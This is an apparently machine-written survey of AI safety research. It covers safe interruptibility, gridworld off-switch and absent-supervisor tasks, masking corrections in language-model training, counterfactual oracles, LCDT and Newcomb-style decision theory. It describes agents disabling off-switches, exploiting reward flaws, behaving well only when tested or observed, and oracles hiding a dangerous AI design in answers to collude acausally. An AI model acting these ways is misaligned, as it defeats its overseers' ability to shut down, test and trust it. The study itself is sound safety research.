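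The model also assumes that overrides depend only on the policy and the state. This excludes a supervisor who acts on facts that affect the reward but that the agent cannot observe, such as the inspector who blocks orders on days when A's stock is defective. A Q-learning assistant would see orders from A go through only on good days, learn that they are worth 10, and keep naming A after the inspector left. According to the theorem, Q-learning learns as if no supervisor existed, but here it would learn to rely on the inspector. This restriction is serious, since real supervisors often intervene because they know something the agent doesn't.

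### The simulation-oversight experiment

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a small task with a flawed reward. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of what it chose. In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which earns −3.

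For each algorithm, all 100 training runs of 10 million steps produced the same policy. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor kept stopping them. From the rewards above, this policy earns an average of 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 per episode, ignoring random exploration. Empirical Sarsa also tried to exploit the flaw in both places, but it accounted for the forced abort and chose the simulation, which earns 0.6. Choosing reality and completing the task as intended in both places would have earned 1.8. The evolution strategy earned the most, with a policy that adapted to the supervisor's check.

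The three value-based algorithms started with the honest policy, because of the order in which the software broke ties, and then learned a worse one through random exploration. An agent that sometimes acts at random will occasionally pass the simulated check and then get a reward of 3 for exploiting in reality. From then on it values exploiting in reality at 3, although it will rarely get the chance.

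Langlois and Everitt nevertheless suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the most desirable of the four algorithms here, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. This is a good reason to use them during development, but it is less helpful to someone who needs the agent to do the task.

### The off-switch and whisky gridworlds

The other two experiments use tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small tests in which an agent moves one cell at a time across a grid. In both tasks, the agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and −1 for each step.

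In the off-switch world, the direct route to the goal passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being frozen until the episode ends. The agent can disable this mechanism by pressing a button off that route. An agent that maximizes reward presses the button, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. In the whisky-and-gold world, a flask of whisky lies on the way to the gold. Drinking it earns a reward of 5, but afterwards 90% of the agent's actions are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want the agent to walk around the flask.

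Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents on the off-switch world. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not. To get Rainbow's result, they had to change its code so that it updated the value of the executed action instead of the one the agent proposed. In the whisky world, Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with Sarsa's update avoided it.

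They attributed the pattern to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, as Orseau and Armstrong had done. An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, including the policy's mistakes. An off-policy algorithm can learn about the best policy while following another. Sarsa and A2C are on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy, so the explanation fitted all the agents tested.

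Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, because it draws the next action in its update from its current policy, yet it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. Orseau and Armstrong had proposed the same change to Sarsa in 2016, so their paper already contained a safely interruptible on-policy algorithm. Langlois and Everitt conclude that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run. For the two forms of Sarsa, that objective depends on whether the update uses a next action drawn from the agent's policy or the action actually taken.

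The experiments tested all four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both worlds, with 15 training runs each in the graphs, although the number is ten in an appendix. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa's result in the off-switch world was a little less clear because some runs moved back and forth between strategies, probably due to a fixed learning rate.

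No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both worlds, because the two worlds are mathematically the same problem. In each, something replaces the agent's later actions, and an algorithm either accounts for this or does not. Q-learning values the cell beyond the whisky as if a sober agent would walk straight from there to the gold, so the drink appears to be worth an extra 5 with no drawback. It also values the corridor as if nobody would freeze the agent there, so the button appears to be a pointless detour. The designers want the agent to avoid the whisky's random actions but accept being frozen in the corridor, and neither the rewards nor the executed actions mark that distinction.

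Designers can choose whether an agent learns to foresee an override by deciding which action the software records. If it records the action the agent proposed, stumbling after drinking whisky becomes one possible result of trying to walk straight, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. If it records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the override. Langlois and Everitt note that recording the proposed action is an option only when the override depends solely on the policy's choice in the current state. It would not work for a supervisor who checks what the policy would do in a simulation. Designers also have to know in advance which overrides they want the agent to foresee.

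It can be useful for an agent to foresee even a legitimate shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that its operators interrupt for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should not resist, but it should arrange its work so that the interruption does little harm. They suggest that preparing for shutdowns in this way may need a completely different solution, because safe interruptibility keeps the agent from foreseeing them.

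### From action values to policy gradients

Developers commonly train language models with a different family of algorithms, policy gradients. These adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when a good result followed it and less probable when a bad one did. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search for a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible.

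Langlois and Everitt included one policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, in a further experiment. The agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but an override rule favours the actions its policy makes least likely. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and received an average reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best action and received −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the best and middle actions and received −0.54, the lowest reward of all. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to later work. The neat division between algorithms that allow for overrides and those that ignore them therefore does not carry over to language models.

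### Training language models on corrected episodes

An episode for a language-model agent is one long text. It contains the model's reasoning and commands, the results tools returned, and sometimes a correction someone else wrote in place of the model's output. Developers have to decide which parts of this text the model should learn to produce.

They do this with a mask. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, and *TrajLong* (2026) gives the usual form for next-token prediction:

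L = −(1 / Σ mₜ) × Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to token xₜ given the preceding tokens, and mₜ is 1 if the model should learn to produce that token and 0 otherwise. A token with mₜ = 0 stays in the text and still influences later predictions, but training does not make the model more likely to write it.

The usual rule in reinforcement learning is to compute the loss only on tokens the model produced. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that developers who forget to mask other tokens end up training the model to predict a search engine's results as if these were its own choices. By the same reasoning, developers should also mask a supervisor's replacement text.

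Overrides still affect what the model learns when the replacement is masked. Suppose a language model controls the warehouse robot and receives one reward for the whole episode. It writes "go outside", and on wet days the operator replaces "carry box" with "stop". The mask removes "stop" from the loss but leaves "go outside", and episodes containing "go outside" earn only 0.5 on average. Training therefore favours sorting, as empirical Sarsa does. If developers discarded the interrupted episodes, this robot would learn to go outside. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce another bias. In the inspector's case, it would leave only the days when A's goods were sound.

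When developers want the model to learn from a correction, they reverse the rule and train on the replacement. Recent experiments mostly use another model as the corrector, since a person's time is expensive. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a weaker "student" model start fixing a software bug, then handed the work to a stronger "expert" at a random turn. The expert received the student's history without being told that another model had written it. The researchers kept only episodes in which the final code passed its tests, and masked the student's turns.

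Lauffer and colleagues' student with 32 billion parameters solved 31.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, before this training and 40% afterwards. When they removed the mask, so that the loss also covered the student's own turns, it solved only 31.8%. With a student of 7 billion parameters, on a different version of the benchmark, the score rose from 13.3% to 17% with or without the mask. The content of the student's turns helps explain the larger model's result. In one episode, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert took over and fixed it. Without the mask, the student is trained to imitate those 29 turns because the expert then succeeded. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could provide the corrections instead.

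Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, separate the executed action from the training target. At each turn, they randomly execute either the student's action or the teacher's, choosing the teacher's less often as training goes on. Either way, the student trains on what the teacher would have done in that situation. An override therefore affects which situations the student encounters but not what it learns to do in them. This resembles Q-learning, except that the standard is the teacher's judgment instead of the reward. On SWE-bench Verified, the method beat the best alternative they trained by 3.9 percentage points with a 4-billion-parameter student and 3.6 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

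Other work applies the loss to different tokens. In *PIVOT* (2026), a teacher takes over partway through a student's answer. Training combines an ordinary reinforcement learning objective with an extra loss, applied only to the teacher's tokens, that pulls the student towards the teacher. *InT* (2026) has a model propose corrections to its own reasoning and then continue from them. Training on the model's original opening and the correction, but not the text that followed, worked much better than training on the whole successful solution. The latter nearly halved the number of distinct problems the model solved. The mask that helped Lauffer and colleagues is therefore not a general rule.

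A person who corrects a model's output may rely on information the model won't have when it works alone. If a buyer changes "supplier A" to "supplier B" after a phone call about defective stock, training on the change teaches the model to prefer B for no reason it could find in the request. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which training episodes contain sentences that depend on written guidance the finished agent won't have. One remedy is to exclude those sentences from the loss but leave them in the text, so that the agent's later steps still follow from what came before. This worked better than giving the sentences less weight. The other remedy is to have a model rewrite the sentences so that they hold without the guidance, and then train on the new version.

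## Outputs that nobody will read or act on

In the filing case, the purchasing assistant's answer goes into a file that nobody opens. Some researchers have proposed AI systems that reason as if nobody will read their answers, even though people usually will. They proposed this because people react to what they read, and a system rewarded for accuracy can earn more reward by giving answers that those reactions make true.

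### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a shop will sell 50 coats next month if nobody sees a forecast. If the staff see a forecast of x, they order stock and advertise to match it, and the shop sells 20 + 0.75x coats. A published forecast of 50 is wrong, because the shop sells 57.5. A published forecast of 80 is right, because 20 + 0.75 × 80 = 80. This is a self-confirming prediction, which comes true because people read it. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists under fairly mild conditions. If a forecasting system's reward depends on the accuracy of its published forecasts, it will learn to publish 80.

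An extra 30 coats may do no harm, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the change is good for anyone. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a highly trusted system that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone doesn't settle which one the system should give. In other cases, accuracy does favour one forecast. Suppose an event will have a probability of 80% if the system announces 80%, and 30% if it announces 30%. A system that maximizes its expected score announces 80%, because an event with a probability of 80% is easier to predict than one with a probability of 30%. It does this whether or not people want the event to happen.

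Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because someone reads them and prevents the harm. But a system rewarded for accurate predictions would earn more reward by predicting harm that nobody can prevent.

### The counterfactual oracle

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) describes a "counterfactual" oracle, which gives the answer that would be correct if nobody read it.

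Someone asks the oracle about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as next month's sales, and the oracle gives an answer o. A random device then erases the answer with a small probability ε. If it doesn't, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. If it does, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to a score S(F, o). The oracle's expected reward is therefore

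ε × E[S(F, o) | erased]

The factor ε is the same for every answer, so the oracle does best by maximizing its score in the erased case. The score must be "proper", meaning that the best answer is the true average of F. One example is −(F − o)². Its expected value is minus the variance of F, minus the squared distance between o and the average of F, so it is highest when o equals that average. The oracle therefore answers E[F | erased], which is 50 for the coat shop. Since nobody reads an erased answer, the answer cannot affect the average it forecasts.

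The oracle's reward is fixed whenever people read its answer, so it answers as if nobody will read it. This is another case of effective disbelief, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's indifference methods.

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted the design to work even for an oracle of unlimited intelligence. They assume that at least one output would persuade people to release the oracle, which could then give itself the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would choose that output. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from it. If people read the answer, the episode has already ended with a reward of 0, and if the answer is erased, it can't persuade anyone. This holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automated scoring system and does not seek rewards beyond the episode.

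An experiment tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was erased, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If investors saw the forecast, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, while a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from episodes in which the forecast was erased. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the public ones, because it was still forecasting what the companies would have earned if investors had not seen a forecast.

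The same idea works for a program that has no reward and only predicts the next item in a sequence of observations. Whenever the device erases a prediction, the record of past observations gets a special mark. For each new prediction, the program assumes that the mark comes next and predicts the observation that would follow it. If no information leaks out, this observation has the same probabilities whatever the program predicts. Comparing the program's predictions with and without the mark also gives a measure of the program's influence. For the coat shop, the two predictions would be 50 and 80.

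### Repeated questions and rival oracles

The design fails if people get an answer from somewhere else after an erasure, so Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle. If the coat shop's manager does this after the device erases the first oracle's answer, the second oracle answers 50. The staff almost certainly read that answer, and the shop sells 57.5. A first oracle that predicts this will answer about 57.5. With a third oracle in reserve, the first will answer about 63.1, and with enough oracles in reserve its answer approaches 80.

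Repeated questions are hard to prevent. Rubi and Johannes expect people who want an answer to rephrase the question and ask it again. The oracle then trains on episodes in which people had already read its answer to nearly the same question.

Rival firms can cause the same problem even if each asks only once. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle disregards its own influence but not the other's. Suppose two oracles forecast the shop's sales, and when the device erases one forecast, the staff respond to the other. If double erasures are rare enough to neglect, each oracle's best answer is 20 plus 0.75 times the other's answer. Both conditions hold only when both oracles answer 80.

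One remedy is a shared random device that erases either both answers or neither, which brings both back to 50 but requires the owners to cooperate. Another is to have the oracle forecast a world without oracles. But people in that world would still want an answer, so they might build an oracle, and the forecast would have to allow for its influence. The designer therefore has to suppose that nobody can build one. Rubi and Johannes see no way to train for this, because no real question resolves in such a world. One of their readers suggests supposing instead that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers, which would leave people no reason to build another.

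Rubi and Johannes also consider having the oracle forecast what would happen if a simpler program with a fixed answer replaced it. If that program always outputs 60, the oracle forecasts 65. This forecast isn't self-fulfilling, but it describes a world more like the real one, in which people do read forecasts.

### Answers linked without causal contact

Two oracles could also cooperate without communicating. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong describes a case where each oracle hides the design of a dangerous AI system in the least significant part of its answer. If the second oracle's answer is erased and people read the first's, they may end up building that system, which then arranges for the second oracle to get the highest score. Each oracle can benefit only from the design in the other's answer. The benefit could be large, because if each answer has an independent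 1% chance of erasure, people read the other answer in 99% of the cases where one is erased.

This resembles the copy case. Under CDT, an oracle has no reason to include the design, because that doesn't cause the other oracle to include it. Under EDT or a policy-based theory, two oracles that reason alike should both include it, because their answers are correlated. Armstrong doesn't claim that such oracles would always do this. It would depend on their decision theories, their rewards and people's precautions.

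Building an oracle that follows CDT removes only part of the danger. If the other oracle is certain to include the design, the resulting AI system could arrange events so that the CDT oracle scores well only if it has included the design too. If the CDT oracle can foresee this, it has a causal reason to include the design.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that each oracle should forecast what would happen if its own algorithm returned a blank answer wherever it runs, including in similar oracles. The other oracle's answer would then also be blank, so it couldn't help. Functional decision theory uses this kind of supposition, and both face the unsolved problem of working out what depends on an algorithm's output. A shared random device that always erases both answers together would be simpler. People would never read one oracle's answer while the other is waiting for its score, so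 neither could help the other.

### The cost of training and the use of the answers

A counterfactual oracle learns slowly. With an erasure rate of 1%, it needs about 10,000 questions to learn from 100 outcomes, and people go without the answers they wanted to those 100 questions. Developers could train the oracle on historical records first and use erasures to keep it up to date. The advantage of erasure over a fixed set of training examples is that the device picks an episode for training only after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't distinguish training questions from the rest, and the two groups don't differ systematically.

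In Holtman's design, the oracle plans its answer using a model of the world, and answers are erased only in that model. No real answers are lost, but the model has to represent correctly how people's reading affects the outcome. Erasing real answers with a random device would make this unnecessary.

The questions must also have outcomes that a machine can check after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if people would test the treatment even without seeing the answer.

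The remaining objection is that the answers are accurate only for a world in which nobody reads them. A manager ordering stock needs to know that the shop will sell 57.5 coats, but the oracle predicts 50. This is a real drawback, but the answer at least has a clear meaning, and a manager who knows how the staff react can calculate 57.5 from it. For some questions, such as next week's weather, reading the answer doesn't change the outcome. And when people want a warning, they want a prediction that assumes nobody reads it, because they need to know what will go wrong if nobody acts.

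### LCDT

Rubi and Johannes argue that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it ignores every effect of its answers. An oracle could forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer and still skew the forecast to influence the real world, for example to get easier questions next time. They compare such an oracle to someone who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman and picks the answer that will impress their friends. They say an oracle that ignored every effect of its answers would be following a decision theory called LCDT, or "lonely" CDT.

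*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes LCDT as a way to prevent AI systems from deceiving people. An LCDT agent evaluates its options on a causal diagram, as a CDT agent does, but first it cuts the last arrow on every path from its decision to another agent's decision or to its own later decisions. In the altered diagram, those decisions depend on a fixed probability distribution over what the agent might do, so its actual choice doesn't affect them. Holtman, commenting on the proposal, observes that LCDT breaks the last link in the path from an answer to people's decisions, while a counterfactual oracle breaks the first.

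For the coat shop, the two methods give different forecasts. If an LCDT forecaster's distribution over its own forecasts has an average of 50, it expects the shop to sell 57.5 whatever it forecasts, so it forecasts 57.5. If the distribution is accurate, its average must equal the forecast the agent then gives. This is only true at 80, so the agent still gives the self-confirming forecast, even though it ignores its influence on the staff. The proposal doesn't specify how to calculate this distribution, but it shows that the choice doesn't matter in most of its test problems.

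In one of those problems, an agent cannot tell whether an overseer is testing it or it is already in use. If it misbehaves in a test, it gains 1 and the overseer stops it. If it behaves well, it moves on, and once it is in use it can gain 4 by misbehaving. An agent that plans ahead has a reason to behave well until the tests are over. An LCDT agent assumes that it cannot influence the overseer, so it sees no advantage in behaving well in tests and misbehaves everywhere. The designers want this because the overseer will then catch the agent during testing.

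LCDT's designers concede that it makes an agent much less useful. The agent can't even ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that the request won't affect what the person does. The designers would therefore use LCDT mainly to simulate other agents. The theory also relies on a diagram that labels every agent correctly. If the diagram represents a person as a mechanism that makes no decisions, LCDT permits deceiving them.

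Readers of the proposal raised further problems. In one example, the agent considers burning a kite that a person is flying. It must assume that burning the kite won't change the person's decisions, so it predicts that they will probably keep steering a kite that no longer exists. Holtman replies that the model will still produce an answer, in which the person mimes flying a kite, but he agrees that bad predictions can lead to bad choices. A defender of LCDT accepts the inconsistency because it arises only when the agent makes a decision, not when it learns about the world.

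In another example, a person must press button A or button B, and the agent rewires them to swap what they do. This determines the effect of the press without influencing which button the person chooses. The reply is that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so an overseer could find it in testing. But if overseers correct only the tricks they notice, the ones they miss would remain. A reader also suggested that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its future self will produce the same output either way. LCDT's defenders answer that it is meant to prevent deception and does not make an agent safe in other ways.

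### An agent told that its output is unused

The purchasing assistant has only a message saying that its answer will go into a file nobody opens. It has no special decision theory or reward. If the message is true and the answer is not evidence of anything that affects the order, choosing either supplier has the same expected value under all three theories, as it does when an override is certain. The case for answering as usual depends mainly on how likely the message is to be true and on what it leaves out.

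If there is a probability p that someone will use the answer after all, naming A is worth 4p more than naming B. Even at p = 0.01 the assistant should name A, as long as the chance of use doesn't depend on the suppliers' circumstances. But if the buyer opens the file only when A has run out of paper, the assistant should name B, because B is the better answer in the only situation where anyone will use it. As with selective overrides, the assistant should consider when its output would take effect, rather than reason as if it had never received the message.

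Being told that nobody is watching is also different from not thinking about an observer at all. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes this point about people in experiments, who start to wonder whether they really are unobserved once they are told so, and may become more candid or more guarded. An AI system that can consider why someone told it this is in a similar position.

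Companies also keep records, and if developers later read an answer or train on it, that answer was not strictly ignored. A sender may honestly say that nobody plans to read an answer, but can rarely promise that nobody ever will. A language model's answer also has a more immediate effect, because any text that stays in the conversation influences the tokens the model writes next.

The output can also reveal the assistant's policy. Suppose the assistant answers carelessly whenever a message says that nobody will read the answer. Anyone who can insert that message can then make it careless about a real order. An agent that chooses a policy in advance would avoid this policy if it expected some of the messages to be false. But if every such message were true, the agent's response to them would not affect any order, so policy-based theories would also give it no reason to prefer a careful answer.

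The best reason for treating the choice as unimportant is that deliberation costs money, and this can exceed the benefit when an answer is unlikely to be used or likely to be overridden. An assistant that believes the message that its output won't be used should give its usual answer if it already has one, but shouldn't spend the company's money working one out. It then loses almost nothing if the message is true and still gives a sensible answer if the message is false.

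### Observed and unobserved behaviour

Experiments have mostly studied the related question of whether systems behave differently when nobody is watching. An early example is the absent-supervisor world from the 2017 gridworlds, where the agent can reach its goal by a long path or by a shorter one across a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether he is there. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if the supervisor is present and none if he is absent. The designers want the agent to take the long path every time.

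Leike and colleagues found that both of their agents, A2C and Rainbow, took the short path across the forbidden tile when the supervisor was absent. They compare the problem to the diesel cars whose engines ran differently during emissions tests. But the two agents were doing what they were rewarded for, because their rewards included no penalty for crossing the tile when the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues suggest penalizing an agent for letting its actions depend on the supervisor's presence, or using random inspections so that it always has a reason to act as if someone is watching. Neither remedy addresses how an agent should treat an ignored output, because crossing the tile has its full effect whether or not anyone sees it.

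Language models receive no such clear signal, but they can often tell a test from ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which leading models, when asked, sorted transcripts into tests and real use with accuracy well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same distinction inside six models using linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. At the best layer of each model, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning it scored a random test prompt above a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' activations carry information about whether a prompt is a test, but a probe can't show that the model uses this information. The probe may also partly be detecting differences in style.

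Other experiments change whether a model appears to believe it is being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that making models more or less aware of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing remarks about being tested in models' written reasoning changed the rate of covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mention a test often behave more safely, and Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that training that gives models knowledge about evaluations may make them safer even if they never mention one. The results on added and removed remarks are stronger evidence that awareness affects behaviour than the correlation between mentioning a test and behaving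 safely, which could arise if prompts that look like tests also encourage caution.

Part of the variation may arise because a test suggests both that someone is reading the output, which is a reason for care, and that nobody will carry it out, which is a reason to treat the choice as inconsequential. *Propensity Inference* (2026) separates the two by independently varying whether a setting included oversight and whether the model's action would be effective. It estimated how each change affected the odds that models in the Claude 4.5 family would mention being tested. The same approach would suit the filing case, where an experimenter would also need to check whether telling the model that nobody will read its answer makes it suspect a test.

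## Outputs that someone has already predicted

The agent here knows that someone has predicted its output but doesn't know what the prediction was. The predictor acted before the agent produced any output, so the agent can't change what the predictor did. In the copy case, CDT was indifferent between the two suppliers because today's output couldn't affect last night's order. But CDT and EDT conflict directly when the output that would be bad news also brings a small, certain gain.

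### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box. Otherwise, it left that box empty. The agent knows all this, including that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

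EDT calculates the value of each choice conditional on making it:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Under EDT, if the predictor's accuracy is R, taking one box is worth R × 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. One box is better whenever R is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 60%, though Neal doubts this. At that accuracy, taking one box is still worth 600,000 under EDT, and taking both is worth 401,000.

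These calculations apply the predictor's record with other people to the agent, which is justified only if the agent knows nothing else that bears on the prediction. Neal describes a philosophy graduate student whose predictor asked her only whether she studied philosophy. She knows that most philosophy students take both boxes, so she can infer before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Even if the predictor is right 99% of the time, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so she should take both under EDT as well.

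### The argument for taking both boxes

CDT reaches its answer without using the predictor's accuracy at all. Its argument has four premises:

1. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and the agent's choice has no effect on them.
2. If the box contains the million, two-boxing yields 1,001,000 and one-boxing yields 1,000,000.
3. If the box is empty, two-boxing yields 1,000 and one-boxing yields 0.
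4. If one act does better than another in every possible state of the world, and the choice between them has no effect on which state is actual, the agent should prefer the act that does better.

It follows that the agent should take both boxes. This is called a dominance argument because one act is better in every state. Premise 4 needs its condition about effects, because without it the premise would support the student's argument that he should not study.

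Nozick illustrated the argument by imagining a friend who can see inside the opaque box but isn't allowed to speak. The agent still knows what the friend would advise, because whatever the friend sees, the friend would want the agent to take both boxes.

Supporters of EDT reject premise 4. They think the condition should also require the choice to provide no evidence about the state of the world, and in Newcomb's problem it provides a great deal.

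### The policy-based argument

Policy-based theories recommend one box for a different reason. Suppose the predictor made its forecast by working out what the agent's decision procedure returns for this problem. The procedure returns the same result for the predictor as for the agent. If that result is "one box", the opaque box is full and the agent leaves with 1,000,000. If it is "two boxes", the agent leaves with 1,000. The agent should therefore choose "one box". On this view, premise 1 is true of the agent's physical movement but false of what the agent really chooses, which is the result of a procedure that the predictor also used.

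This argument depends on how the predictor works, while EDT's depends only on how often the predictor is right. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor might reach 80% accuracy using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. EDT values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But a bowling score doesn't change with the result of the agent's decision procedure, so a policy-based agent that knew the predictor used only such records would have no clear reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

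The answer is less clear if the predictor learned what bowling scores indicate by observing people who reason as the agent does, because their choices might count as results of the same procedure as the agent's. How similar two reasoners must be for this to hold is part of an unsolved problem in functional decision theory, which is how to work out what depends on what.

### A gene that causes both the act and the disease

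Nozick also described a case that makes EDT's reasoning look much worse. A gene causes a terrible disease in middle age and also inclines people towards an academic career. A woman who doesn't know whether she has the gene is deciding whether to go to graduate school. The case has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem, and Sjölander notes that statisticians would call it confounding.

Suppose half of all people have the gene, and everyone who has it gets the disease. Of the people with the gene, 80% choose an academic career, compared with 20% of those without it. The career has a value of 10 to her, and the disease has a value of −100. Given that she chooses the career, the probability that she has the gene is 0.8, so the expected value is 10 − 80 = −70. Given that she declines, the probability is 0.2 and the expected value is −20. EDT therefore seems to recommend declining, although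 this would do nothing to protect her. CDT recommends the career, because it adds 10 whether or not she has the gene.

Defenders of EDT usually reply with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by making people want an academic career, she can notice that she wants one. That desire is evidence that she has the gene, and once she has taken it into account, her decision adds no further evidence. The expected harm from the disease is then the same for both options, so EDT also recommends the career.

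Neal finds this defence too clever. He suspects that most people reach the right answer by intuitive causal reasoning, and that the defence removes causation from the explanation afterwards. He also constructs a version it doesn't cover, in which everyone has the same desires and knows the same facts, but the gene affects which decision theory people find convincing. People then have no feeling to notice before they decide, so EDT again seems to advise against the act.

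The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, considers such a gene absurd. He argues that a realistic gene would also influence people who have never heard of the correlation, so it must work through desires rather than decision rules. Neal answers that everyone could know about the correlation. Ellery Eells argued that rational people with the same beliefs and desires would all use the same rule, whatever their genes. But as Neal observes, the debate about Newcomb's problem shows that people can be wrong about decision theory for decades despite careful thought.

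The tickle defence works against the ordinary medical cases, which are the ones that make EDT look foolish. Neal's version is a genuine conflict, but few people have firm intuitions about it. It also closely resembles Newcomb's problem, so someone who one-boxes may accept EDT's advice in both.

### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

The best-known objection to CDT is that its followers end up poorer. Most one-boxers leave with a million and most two-boxers with a thousand, so a one-boxer can ask, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally. The two-boxer never had a chance to take a million. She took all the money available to her, while each one-boxer gave up an extra $1,000.

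Neal supports this reply with what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor makes one prediction for a whole population and fills everyone's opaque box if most members would one-box. Participants know that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. A participant who considers herself typical, and initially thinks the two proportions equally likely, should think that most members probably choose as she does. Under EDT, she should therefore take one box, since the expected values are the same as before, 800,000 for one-boxing and 201,000 for two-boxing. But everyone in a population has the same amount in the opaque box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

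The objection therefore depends on which people one compares. Within each population, two-boxers are richer. Across both populations combined, one-boxers are richer on average, because most of them belong to the population with full boxes. A supporter of EDT can say that the second comparison is the relevant one, since the participant doesn't know which population she belongs to. So appealing to wealth doesn't settle the dispute without an argument for one comparison over the other.

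Sjölander proposes measuring a decision theory by the effects of enforcing it across a whole population, for example through education. This measure distinguishes the gene case from the predictor case. Teaching everyone to avoid academic careers would deprive them of those careers without preventing any disease. Teaching everyone to one-box would make them rich, provided that the teaching came before the prediction and the predictor took account of it. If the predictor had already filled the boxes, the teaching would cost each former two-boxer $1,000.

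Even a developer who accepts causal decision theory has a causal reason to build an AI system that one-boxes, if the predictor will examine the finished system before predicting its outputs. One-boxers need not be irrational to succeed, because the predictor responds to the output it expects, whatever reasoning leads to it. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is better to become a one-boxer beforehand and still hold that two-boxing is the rational choice once the boxes are full.

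### When the predictor runs the agent

The dispute changes if the predictor forecasts by running the agent. Neal argues that predicting people with, say, 99.99% accuracy would require simulating their thoughts in detail, along with any accidents that might influence a decision, such as a pencil breaking. He doubts this is possible for humans, partly because quantum physics rules out copying a physical state perfectly without disturbing it. But digital computers are designed to make copying easy, so a predictor could run an exact copy of an AI system in an identical artificial environment and forecast its choice perfectly.

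An agent that knows the predictor works by simulating it has to consider that it may be the simulation. If it is, the predictor will use its output to decide how to fill the box, and nobody will carry that output out. Being told "this is the real decision" doesn't settle the question, because a good simulation would contain the same message.

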